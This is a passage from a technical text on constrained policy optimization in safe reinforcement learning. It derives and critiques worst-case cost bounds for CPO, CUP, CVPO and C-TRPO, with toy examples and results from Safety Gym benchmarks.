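Let D be the average KL divergence between the candidate and the current policy over the states in the data. The KL version of the bound adds √2 γ ε_C/(1−γ)² × √D to the surrogate cost. For rewards, subtracting the corresponding term gives a lower bound on the candidate's return. The guaranteed update uses both bounds:

maximize E[A(s, a)] − α√D
subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] + β√D ≤ b

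Here A is the reward advantage, and both averages run over states from the data and actions from the candidate. The coefficients are α = √2 γ ε/(1−γ) and β = √2 γ ε_C/(1−γ)², where ε is the counterpart of ε_C for rewards. (The objective leaves out a factor of 1/(1−γ), so α has one fewer.)

If the current policy is within the limit, it is a feasible choice and makes the objective zero. The best candidate therefore has an objective of at least zero, so its return is no lower than the current policy's. Its cost return is at most b because the left side of the constraint is an upper bound on that cost. So if the initial policy is within the limit, every later policy is too.

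The constraint allows only small steps. The robot in the hazard example chooses "fast" with probability 0.1 and enters the hazard state whenever it does. With γ raised from 0.9 to 0.995, its cost return is 18.1. Suppose the limit is 40 and a higher probability of "fast" brings more reward. Even with the exact ε_C for each candidate policy, the constraint lets the probability rise only to 0.113, where the true cost return is 20.3, about half the limit.

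Achiam and colleagues expected the guaranteed update to take steps too small in practice, and they did not test it. A real algorithm cannot compute ε_C exactly, and replacing it with a single worst-case constant would make the steps even smaller.

### The update with a trust region

CPO removes both penalties and adds a limit δ on the average KL divergence:

maximize E[A(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ b and D ≤ δ

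The constraint now applies to the surrogate cost alone. The worst case follows in one step from the KL bound. Any solution has a surrogate cost of at most b, and its error term is at most 2γ ε_C/(1−γ)² × √(δ/2). Since 2√(δ/2) equals √(2δ),

J_C(π') ≤ b + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)².

Achiam and colleagues call this Proposition 2. The excess is measured relative to b, not to the current policy's cost, so violations do not add up from one update to the next. The proposition holds even if the current policy is above the limit, as long as the trust region contains a candidate whose surrogate cost is at most b.

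A similar argument shows that the return can fall by at most √(2δ) γ ε/(1−γ)² in one update. This argument does require the current policy to be within the limit, because it compares the solution with leaving the policy unchanged.

For the robot with γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the trust region allows the probability of "fast" to rise to 0.147. The true cost return is then 25.6, well below the limit of 40. But Proposition 2 guarantees only that the cost return is at most about 280, even though no policy can exceed 200 when each step costs at most 1.

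### How large the permitted excess is

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. With these values √(2δ) is 0.141 and 1/(1−γ)² is 40,000, so the permitted excess is about 5,629 times ε_C. The cost limits in the same experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10.

The experiments used five combinations of robot and task. In the Gather tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it collects, and there are eight bombs. In the Circle tasks, it incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe zone, so the episode length and discount factor determine the largest possible cost return. The last column shows how small ε_C would have to be for Proposition 2 to rule out anything.

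| Task | Cost limit b | Largest possible cost return | ε_C above which the bound is vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0014 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0014 |
| Point-Circle | 5 | 56 | 0.009 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 184 | 0.031 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 199 | 0.034 |

After its trust-region step, the robot in the hazard example has an ε_C of 0.043, which is higher than any value in that column.

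If ε_C is 0.1, the permitted excess is 563. Reducing it to 1 with the same ε_C would require a δ of about 3×10⁻⁸, more than 300,000 times smaller than the paper's. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, since ε_C shrinks as the step gets smaller. If ε_C is 0.1 at δ = 0.01 and falls in proportion to the step, the permitted excess falls roughly in proportion to δ, and a δ of about 1.8×10⁻⁵ is enough to reduce it to 1. The steps would still be about 24 times shorter than those in the experiments.

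Proposition 2 is useful even when the bound is vacuous. It shows that reducing δ reduces the worst-case excess, so an engineer who sees violations has a sound reason to shrink the trust region. It also shows that lengthening the horizon from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.995 loosens the bound by raising the multiplier of ε_C from about 1,400 to 5,629.

The derivation also determines the form of the update, which limits the KL divergence averaged over the states in the data and uses a surrogate cost that starts from a fresh measurement of J_C(π). An ordinary policy gradient step instead limits the distance between the old and new network parameters, but a small change in parameters can change the action probabilities a lot.

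The abstract of the 2017 paper describes CPO as having "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and the same phrase appears in OmniSafe's documentation. The numbers do not support this description, however, because an excess of several hundred over a limit of 10 is not near satisfaction. Any claim that CPO stays close to the limit has to be based on experiments.

### Computing the step

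A policy network has thousands of parameters, so solving the trust-region problem exactly is impractical. Achiam and colleagues approximate it near the current policy. Let x be the change in the parameters, g_R the gradient of the reward surrogate and g_C the gradient of the surrogate cost. Let c = J_C(π) − b, which is negative when the current policy is within the limit. The approximate problem is

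maximize g_R·x subject to c + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Reward and cost are now linear in x. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so its first nonzero term is quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CPO through this simplified problem.

A two-parameter example illustrates the solution. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.01, so the trust region is a disc of radius 0.141. Let g_R = (3, 4), g_C = (5, 0) and c = −0.2. The step that ignores cost goes along g_R to (0.085, 0.113) and raises the predicted cost by 0.42, more than the available 0.2. CPO instead moves to (0.04, 0.136), where the edge of the disc meets the line on which the predicted cost equals the limit. The predicted cost rises by 0.2, and the predicted reward gain falls only from 0.71 to 0.66.

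In general the solution has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹ (g_R − ν g_C),

where λ sets the length of the step and ν is the weight on cost relative to reward. In the example λ is 29.5 and ν is 0.36. The algorithm finds these two numbers by solving the dual problem, which has one variable for the trust region and one for each cost limit, however many parameters the network has. With a single cost limit there is a closed formula. (The appendix of the 2017 paper derives the formula for xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the ½. Anyone who copies it must replace δ with 2δ, or the KL divergence of the step will be half the intended value.)

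Inverting H would also take too long for a large network. The conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure, approximates H⁻¹g_R and H⁻¹g_C without forming the inverse.

Because of these approximations, the proposed step may leave the trust region or break the surrogate constraint. A backtracking line search therefore tests the step on the batch and shortens it until the sampled reward, cost and KL divergence are acceptable. The proof of Proposition 2 requires only that the new policy's surrogate cost is at most b and its average KL divergence is at most δ. If the line search could check both conditions exactly, Proposition 2 would hold despite the linear and quadratic approximations.

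The formal guarantee no longer holds because the line search uses estimates, which contain both sampling error and the cost critic's error. The line search also reuses the batch that produced the step. If an action's cost looks lower in that batch than it really is, the error both pushes the policy toward the action and helps the step pass the line search.

OmniSafe's implementation loosens the test further. Its line search accepts a sampled KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target, which raises the worst-case excess by about 22% for a given ε_C. If the current policy's cost is above the limit, the test requires only that the sampled surrogate cost does not rise. The accepted policy may then have a surrogate cost above b, and Proposition 2 no longer applies to it.

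### Recovery steps and cost shaping

After a bad update, the current policy can be so far above the limit that no step within the trust region brings the predicted cost back to b. In the two-parameter example, the largest possible reduction in predicted cost is 0.141 × 5 = 0.71. If the policy exceeds the limit by 0.8, the approximate problem has no solution. For a single cost limit, Achiam and colleagues then use a recovery step,

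x = −√(2δ / (g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C)) × H⁻¹ g_C,

which lowers the predicted cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores reward. In the example, this leaves a predicted violation of 0.09 for the next update to remove. The line search follows as usual. Neither the cost guarantee nor the reward guarantee covers such a step, since both assume that the trust-region problem has a solution.

To make violations less likely, the paper adds a safety margin through cost shaping, which replaces the cost C with C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is never negative. A policy's return under C⁺ is then at least as high as its true cost return, so keeping the C⁺ return below b also keeps the true cost return below b.

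Δ is the estimated probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which is 5 in Point-Circle and 20 in the tasks with more complex robots. A small neural network predicts this probability and is trained again at every update. The added cost appears before the robot reaches the unsafe state, which gives the algorithm a smoother signal than a cost that is zero almost everywhere.

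Any nonnegative Δ makes C⁺ an upper bound on C, so the margin is valid even if the predictor is poor. A poor predictor may, however, make the margin too small to absorb the errors or so large that it blocks useful behavior. The margin's size is unrelated to the excess in Proposition 2. To cover that excess, the margin would have to be many times the cost limit.

### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated robots: a point mass with 2 action dimensions, a four-legged "ant" with 8 and a simple humanoid with 10. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running along a wide circle but must stay in a strip narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages it from leaving the strip. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and must avoid bombs. The humanoid did only Circle. The researchers ran 5 random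 seeds for each point-mass task and 10 for the others.

One comparison method was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which optimizes reward alone. It exceeded the limits, which confirmed that the constraints conflicted with the best behavior for reward. The other was primal-dual optimization (PDO), which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight ν after each batch:

ν ← max(0, ν + 0.01 × (J_C(π) − b))

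PDO used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the main difference was that CPO calculates ν afresh for each update, while PDO adjusts its weight only after the cost has changed. In Ant-Circle, the ant learned to run at around iteration 350, and the cost spiked before the weight had risen enough. Starting PDO with a weight of 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could substantially reduce the reward.

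CPO approximately enforced the constraint in all five environments, and with the point mass it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. Fixed penalties did much worse in Ant-Circle, where a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

The main comparison plots the shaped cost C⁺ in every environment except Point-Gather, where episodes last only 15 steps and the researchers used no shaping. The other results are therefore less direct evidence about the true cost. A separate ablation measured the true cost with and without shaping. Shaping generally improved compliance and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without shaping, CPO still came close to satisfying the constraint.

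The researchers estimated advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which blends observed costs with the critic's predictions according to a parameter between 0 and 1. For the ant and the humanoid, setting this parameter to 1 for costs led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The researchers chose 0.5 after a search, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. None of γ, δ and ε_C depends on this parameter, so the bound in Proposition 2 is the same for the safe and unsafe settings.

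### Later tests

The result did not hold on harder tasks. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO in the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, with three seeds each, no cost shaping and a cost limit of 25. They divided each algorithm's excess over the limit by that of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which ignores cost. CPO averaged 0.593, so it removed only about 40% of the violation. TRPO and PPO scored 0.018 and 0.026 when each used an adaptive cost weight, a rule much like PDO's.

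CPO earned more reward than these methods: 0.78 of PPO's return, compared with their 0.33 and 0.24. It failed most clearly with a four-legged robot called Doggo, where it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did. The adaptive methods avoided violations with Doggo but earned almost no reward.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's constraint violations to approximation errors and acknowledge that their results contradict the 2017 comparison. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes Safety Gym as the benchmark that exposed "the limits of CPO". His group then turned to methods that adjust the cost weight with a feedback controller.

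Sampling error alone can be large in these tasks. For the simpler robots, a batch contained 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the average would be about 4.6, or 18% of the limit. If errors are equally likely in both directions, an algorithm that aims for the limit without a margin ends up above it about half the time.

Safety Gym's constraint also differs from the one in Proposition 2, because it limits the undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps, while the proposition applies to the discounted cost. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step has an episode cost of 25, but its discounted cost return at γ = 0.99 is 2.5.

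Recent tests with better-tuned software find smaller violations. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, trained CPO in OmniSafe with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Final costs for seven tasks appear below, next to those of PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adaptive cost weight. The Button and Goal tasks involve navigating around hazards, and the other three penalize excessive speed.

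| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 |

CPO finished 8% to 33% above the limit in four of the seven tasks. In CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 25, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain this. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in three tasks, but never by more than 7%. *KFCPO* (2025) also reports that CPO exceeded the limit in CarGoal, and gives approximation error as one reason.

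None of these violations contradicts Proposition 2. With the settings in *CSPO* (γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01), the proposition permits an excess of 1,400 times ε_C. An ε_C of 0.006 would be enough to allow the largest excess in the table, 8.3, even if 8.3 were a discounted cost and every estimate were exact.

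## CUP, CVPO and C-TRPO: changes to the surrogate, the update and the divergence

Later methods keep the cost inequality behind CPO but change how they use it. CUP builds the surrogate cost from a different advantage estimate, CVPO splits the update into two steps, and C-TRPO replaces the KL divergence with a divergence that grows near the cost limit.

### CUP: generalized advantage estimates

CPO's inequality assumes exact cost advantages, while real implementations estimate them. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, restate the inequality for generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the estimator that CPO's experiments also used. It starts from the temporal-difference error δ_t = c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), which is the earlier δ_f with a cost critic V as f. This error measures how much costlier one observed step was than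 the critic predicted. GAE adds up these errors with decreasing weights:

Â_C(s_t, a_t) = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed step and relies on the critic for everything after it. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the observed discounted cost minus V(s_t), which is noisy but unaffected by the critic's errors in later states. If the critic is exact, the estimate is correct on average for every λ.

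After collecting its factors, the cost bound of Yang and colleagues reads

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + (1−γλ)/(1−γ) × E[Â_C(s, a)] + K × 2γε/(1−γ)² × E[TV(s)],

with K = (1−λ)(1 + γλ(|S|−1)), where |S| is the number of states. The actions come from π'. The states come from a modified version of d^π that gives more weight to the starting states as λ grows and contains nothing else at λ = 1.

At λ = 0, the factor K is 1 and the bound has the same form as CPO's. But the coefficient ε is larger than ε_C because the paper takes the absolute value of each temporal-difference error before averaging over actions, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. In the hazard example with γ = 0.9, ε is 0.215 and ε_C is 0.083.

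For larger λ, the result depends on the number of states in the environment. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a common choice, K is 0.097 for two states and 47 for a thousand, and it exceeds 1 at 22 states or more. A simulated robot with continuous positions has infinitely many states, so K is infinite for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the robot tasks in the paper's experiments.

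A separate problem is that the bound as printed fails at λ = 1 and, by continuity, for values close enough to it. K is zero at λ = 1, which would mean that the surrogate never underestimates the cost. The toy robot from the first section is a counterexample. It starts far from the hazard, where the candidate's expected advantage is 0.0099, so the bound puts the candidate's cost return at no more than 1.00, but the true value is 3.96. The paper's Theorem 1 has a more careful first term, which also reweights later actions, but it gives 2.97, which is still too low. The error term covers only the change in the modified state distribution, which at λ = 1 always consists of the starting states, and omits the change in the later states that enter the sum of temporal-difference errors.

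In the first version of *CUP*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) claimed a bound tighter than CPO's. Their constant had the number of states times the number of actions in the denominator, so for large environments the error term shrank as the environment grew. In the later version, they moved the number of states to the numerator and presented CPO's bound as a special case of the new one.

The algorithm itself first maximizes the estimated reward advantage minus a penalty α√KL, ignoring cost. It then looks for the policy closest to the result that satisfies

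surrogate cost + β√KL ≤ b.

Unlike CPO, CUP keeps a safety margin that grows with the policy change, although its coefficient β is tuned rather than taken from the theorem. The paper's guarantee allows the cost to exceed b by an amount proportional to β. With β = 0 it would allow no excess, which can't be right because the condition then limits only the surrogate cost. At b = 3 and λ = 0, the toy candidate passes this condition with a surrogate cost of 2.97.

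In experiments with ten seeds, CUP's average cost ended below the limit in all five simulated-robot tasks of the main comparison. In Ant, where the limit was 103, CUP had a cost of 99 and a reward of 1,744, while CPO had a cost of 121 and a reward of 1,030.

### CVPO: a fitting step without a cost constraint

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), which Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separates the choice of good actions from the training of the network. In the first step it computes, for each state in a batch, an action distribution q that maximizes expected reward while respecting the cost limit and staying within a KL distance δ₁ of the current policy. The solution has a closed form:

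q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp( [Q(s, a) − ν Q_C(s, a)] / η )

Here Q and Q_C are the action values for reward and cost. Actions with high reward and low cost gain probability. Solving a convex problem with only two variables gives the weight ν on cost and the temperature η, which controls how sharply q concentrates on the best actions.

For a robot with continuous actions, q is only a set of weights on sampled actions, but the robot needs a policy for every state. The second step therefore fits the network to q, keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy at or below δ. This step has no cost constraint, so the fitted policy may have a higher constraint cost than q if the network cannot represent q or the trust region keeps it from matching q.

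The worst case follows from the same KL inequality as CPO's. CPO's constraint keeps the surrogate cost, J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], at or below b. CVPO has no such constraint, so the proof has to bound the two terms separately. It assumes that the current policy is within the limit, which gives J_C(π) ≤ b, and uses the fact that the average expected advantage cannot exceed the largest one, ε_C. With CPO's error term added, this gives

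J_C(π') ≤ b + ε_C/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)².

The middle term is the error added by the unconstrained fit. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it adds 100 ε_C to the 1,400 ε_C that CPO already permits, an increase of about 7%. It matters more for small trust regions. At δ = 0.00005, the two terms are about equal.

CVPO's guarantee also requires more than CPO's, since it doesn't cover updates that start from a policy above the limit. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a recovery result. Suppose a safe policy π leads to an unsafe π'. The fit kept π' within δ of π, so if δ is smaller than δ₁, the next search for q has at least one safe solution, π itself. The recovery applies to q, though, and the network is still fitted to q in another step without a cost constraint.

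In five navigation tasks with ten seeds each, CVPO collected 100 to 1,000 times less cumulative cost than other methods for the same reward. Part of this advantage comes from reusing old data, so the robot takes fewer steps. CPO exceeded the cost limit in the Goal and Button tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL limit from CVPO's fitting step, the agent exceeded the cost limit in Car-Button. This fits the theory, because the worst-case bound becomes infinite without the KL limit.

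### C-TRPO: a barrier inside the divergence

In CPO, the cost constraint has no effect until the step reaches the limit. The policy can therefore move straight to the limit, where a small estimation error is enough to make it exceed it. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), introduced in *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), changes the shape of the trust region so that the policy slows down before it reaches the limit.

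Let m be the current policy's margin below the cost limit and m' the candidate's. The paper measures cost per discounted step, so m = (1−γ)(b − J_C(π)). Take a convex function φ on the positive numbers whose slope becomes infinite at zero, such as −ln x or x ln x, and define

D_φ(x||y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ'(y)(x − y).

This is the vertical gap at x between φ and its tangent at y. It is zero when x = y and positive otherwise. (Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence.) The new measure of policy change is

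D_C = average KL divergence + β × D_φ(m||m'),

where β sets the strength of the barrier. For φ = −ln x the second part is β × [m/m' − 1 − ln(m/m')], which grows without limit as the candidate's margin m' approaches zero. The version with x ln x does the same. A candidate above the limit has a negative margin, for which φ has no value, and the method counts its divergence as infinite.

Neither part of D_C can be negative, so every candidate with D_C ≤ δ has a barrier term of at most δ. The barrier term is finite only if the margin is positive, so a policy that starts strictly below the limit stays there, whatever the size of ε_C. With the logarithmic barrier, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the margin can shrink by at most 13% per update.

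However, m' contains J_C(π'), the true cost return of a candidate policy that has never been run. The algorithm would need this value for every candidate to find the edge of the trust region.

### What the computable version gives up

C-TRPO therefore replaces the true change in cost with the surrogate change. If A is the average cost advantage E[A_C(s, a)] over states from the data and actions from the candidate, the predicted margin is m − A, and the barrier becomes D_φ(m − A||m). This keeps the surrogate cost at or below b, as CPO's constraint does. The true cost can still exceed b because the barrier, like the surrogate, does not account for the change in visited states.

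The choice of φ weakens the barrier further. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues use φ = x ln x, for which the computable barrier is

A − (m − A) × ln( m/(m − A) ).

When the surrogate cost reaches the limit, A equals m and this expression also equals m, so its value is finite, although its slope is infinite. The candidate is now the first argument of D_φ, and in that position the divergence with x ln x no longer grows without bound, though with −ln x it still would. If β times the margin is smaller than δ, the barrier alone can't keep a candidate away from the limit.

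The effect occurs in the toy robot example even with exact averages. Suppose the cost limit is 1.4, with γ = 0.99, β = 1 and δ = 0.01. The current policy goes straight with probability 0.1 and has a cost return of 0.99. A candidate policy with probability 0.12 has a surrogate cost of 1.386. Its KL divergence is 0.0021 and its barrier term is 0.0035, so the total of 0.0056 is inside the trust region. But its true cost return is 1.426, which is above the limit, so the update leaves the safe set. A logarithmic barrier would assign this candidate a value of 2.4 and reject it, but that value also depends on the surrogate cost.

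To compute a step, C-TRPO approximates the divergence by a quadratic function, which is finite everywhere. For φ = x ln x, the matrix H from CPO's update becomes H + (β/m) g_C g_Cᵀ, where g_C is the gradient of the cost. The added term narrows the trust region in the direction that changes the cost, more so as the margin m shrinks. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, with a margin of 0.2 and β = 1, the step becomes (0.0008, 0.141), which is almost parallel to the cost limit. It raises the predicted cost by only 0.004, compared with the full 0.2 for CPO's step, and the predicted reward gain falls from 0.66 to 0.57.

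A line search and, if needed, recovery steps follow, as in CPO. Unlike in CPO, recovery continues until the cost is below a chosen fraction of b (80% in the experiments), which keeps the policy from staying at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that in an idealized version, with infinitely small steps, exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy, the policy never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe policy. The toy update takes a finite step, so it doesn't contradict this result.

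### The guarantee for a finite step

For the computable update, the paper's Proposition 4.3 gives a worst case much like CPO's. In terms of the cost return J_C, it says that

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] + √(2δ(β)) γ ε_C/(1−γ)²,

with δ(β) = δ − β D_φ(m − A||m). The proof takes one line. The KL divergence and the barrier term together are at most δ, so the KL divergence alone is at most δ minus the barrier term, and this smaller number goes into the KL inequality. Since the barrier term is never negative, δ(β) ≤ δ.

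The gain is modest. For the toy candidate, δ(β) is 0.0065, which reduces the multiplier of ε_C from 1,400 to about 1,130. With ε_C at 0.022, the error term falls from 31 to 25, still far above the surrogate's true error of 0.04 and the cost limit of 1.4. The inequality is as loose as before, and the barrier only guarantees that an update uses less of the allowed KL divergence when it changes the predicted cost.

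Two details can mislead anyone who compares this proposition with CPO's. The first is that Milosevic and colleagues multiply cost returns by 1−γ, so their error term has 1/(1−γ) where CPO's has 1/(1−γ)². This is the same bound on a different scale, not a tighter one. The conversion is valid only if the advantages keep their usual scale, but the paper's definitions multiply them by 1−γ too. Taken literally, those definitions make the bound false. In the hazard example, the TV version would cap the candidate's cost return at 1.04, although the true value is 1.525.

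The C-TRPO bound permits a smaller violation than CPO's guarantee, because δ(β) ≤ δ makes the error term smaller. The bound is described in the text as "higher" than CPO's, which sounds like it permits a larger violation.

### The 2025 benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods, including CPO and CUP, on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with five seeds per task. They used β = 1 throughout. Besides final cost and reward, they measured cumulative violation, the total excess over the cost limit across all training iterations. Iterations below the limit count as zero, so low costs late in training cannot offset earlier violations.

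In the combined results, C-TRPO's reward was competitive with the best methods, and its final cost was below the limit, unlike CPO's and CUP's. Its cumulative violation was lower than the other high-reward methods'. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which subtracts a fixed-weight penalty when the cost exceeds the limit, had an even lower cumulative violation. The first four tasks below penalize speed, and the others involve navigation.

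| Task | Violation: CPO | C-TRPO | P3O | Reward: CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,324 | 244 | 11 | 3,107 | 3,099 | 3,123 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,142 | 105 | 228 | 2,824 | 2,834 | 3,020 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 | 1,696 | 1,669 | 1,634 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 186 | 0 | 5,570 | 5,513 | 5,492 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 0.9 |
| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
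| PointPush | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| CarButton | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Compared with CPO, C-TRPO reduced cumulative violation by 70% to 91% in Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and by 35% in RacecarCircle, with almost the same reward. In PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton, where a robot has to steer around obstacles, cumulative violation differed by 4% or less. These are also the tasks where C-TRPO's final cost stayed above the benchmark's usual limit of 25, at 29.6, 27.1 and 36.8. The average over eight tasks therefore doesn't show how little the barrier helped in these three.

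P3O had less cumulative violation than C-TRPO in six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to the wide margin P3O keeps below the limit, which they say reduces its reward. The table supports the claim about reward in RacecarCircle and PointGoal, where P3O earned 3% and 27% of C-TRPO's reward. In the speed tasks, P3O's reward was at most about 2% lower than C-TRPO's, and in HalfCheetah and Ant it was higher.

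CUP did worse here than in its own paper. Its final cost was 71.5 in CarButton, 45.2 in PointGoal and 40.7 in HalfCheetah.

C-TRPO differs from CPO in both the barrier and the lower recovery threshold, so the C-TRPO paper also tests the two changes separately. The threshold reduced violations for both methods. C-TRPO without the threshold still had a lower cumulative violation than CPO with it, so the barrier itself has an effect. In Ant, violations rose with the amount of noise added to the cost critic's output. The barrier depends on estimates of the margin and the cost advantage, and it is most sensitive to them near the limit.

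### CSPO and a second comparison

*CSPO* offers an independent test of C-TRPO alongside a method of its own, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization. That method adjusts a cost weight during training, as PPO-Lagrangian does, and adds a correction whenever the surrogate cost is above the limit. The correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters. If the excess is g and the cost gradient has length G, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/G in a linear approximation. The method adds a penalty of

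(α/2) × g²/G²

to its objective, and the gradient of this penalty points along that shortest step with α times its length. In the two-parameter example, an excess of 0.8 and a gradient of length 5 give a distance of 0.16. An α of 0.3 then asks for a step of 0.048. A fixed penalty weight would push hardest where the cost is steepest, and could overshoot there.

C-TRPO was tested in the same nine-task comparison that supplied CPO's recent results in the previous section. It met the limit of 25 in all five speed tasks, with final costs between 15.3 and 23.2. Of the four navigation tasks, it met the limit only in PointGoal, where it ended at 24.8. It ended at 34.8 in CarButton, 28.9 in PointButton and 28.3 in CarGoal, all above CPO's final costs. It also earned less reward than CPO in all four navigation tasks. This matches the earlier benchmark, where the barrier helped with speed limits but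 did little for navigation.

CSPO ended within the limit in all nine tasks and had the highest reward in PointGoal and PointButton among the methods that did so. In HalfCheetah its reward was 2,008, below C-TRPO's 2,749. CSPO used a separately chosen α for each family of tasks, 0.85 for speed and 0.3 for navigation, which may have helped it against methods with a single setting.

Its theory is also weaker in that the paper gives no upper bound on the cost after a complete update, although it proves that a sufficiently small gradient step reduces a sufficiently large violation. The method with the best final costs in this comparison therefore lacks the kind of worst-case guarantee that CPO, CVPO and C-TRPO have.

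## Replay data and limits on tail costs: off-policy TRC

Most of the bounds so far compare the candidate policy with the policy that collected the data, so an algorithm needs a fresh batch of trajectories before each update. An algorithm can collect less new data if it keeps old trajectories in a replay buffer and uses them for many updates. There are then three policies: the behavior policy μ, which collected the stored data, the current policy π, and the candidate π'.

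### The error with stored data

The surrogate for this case comes from Meng, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Off-Policy Trust Region Policy Optimization Method With Monotonic Improvement Guarantee*, who developed it for rewards. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, apply it to costs:

replay surrogate = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × the average of A_C(s, a), with s drawn from d^μ and a from π'

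The states come from the buffer, and the weights π'(a|s)/μ(a|s) correct for the actions having been drawn from μ instead of π'. The advantages are still measured against the current policy π, not μ. The starting value J_C(π) also depends on π, so the algorithm needs some fresh trajectories to measure it.

The error of this surrogate follows from the performance-difference identity. The identity averages the candidate's expected cost advantage Ā(s) over d^π', while the surrogate averages it over d^μ, so the error is

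1/(1−γ) × Σ_s [d^π'(s) − d^μ(s)] Ā(s).

Let D(μ, π') be the largest TV distance between μ and π' in any state. The lemma on state distributions holds for any two policies, so the L1 gap between d^π' and d^μ is at most 2γ/(1−γ) × D(μ, π'). The other factor involves a different pair of policies: as with fresh data, the absolute value of Ā(s) is at most 2 D(π, π') × max|A_C|. Multiplying the two limits gives

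| error | ≤ 4γ max|A_C|/(1−γ)² × D(μ, π') × D(π, π').

Here max|A_C| is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. Kim and Oh write it as ε_C, but it is larger than the ε_C of the earlier sections, which averages the advantage over the candidate's actions before taking the maximum.

In the hazard-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the buffer holds data from a slower policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.05. As before, the current policy chooses it with probability 0.1 and the candidate with probability 0.2. The replay surrogate estimates the candidate's cost return as 1.616, while the true value is 1.525. With D(μ, π') = 0.15, D(π, π') = 0.1 and max|A_C| = 0.743, the error term is 4.01. The resulting upper bound of 5.63 is vacuous, because even a robot that always chooses "fast" has a cost return of 4.74.

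The product form explains why old data can still be useful. If the candidate equals the current policy, D(π, π') is zero and the surrogate is exact, however old the data are. For a small update, the second factor keeps the error small:

| Candidate's probability of "fast" | Error with fresh data | Error with stored data | Error term with stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0578 | 0.0904 | 4.01 |
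| 0.15 | 0.0150 | 0.0313 | 1.34 |
| 0.11 | 0.0006 | 0.0039 | 0.16 |

However, the surrogate is less accurate for small updates when the data are stored rather than fresh. With fresh data, both factors shrink with the update, so the error is quadratic. When the data are stored, D(μ, π') approaches the fixed distance between μ and π, so the error shrinks only in proportion to the update, and the surrogate has the wrong slope at the current policy. In the example, the surrogate cost rises by 7.90 per unit of probability, while the true cost rises by 7.58.

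In this case, the surrogate computed from the stored data slightly overestimates the robot's cost, but it can also underestimate it. With data from a policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.3, the slope is 6.50 and the surrogate for the candidate is 1.476, which is below the true cost.

### Data from several policies

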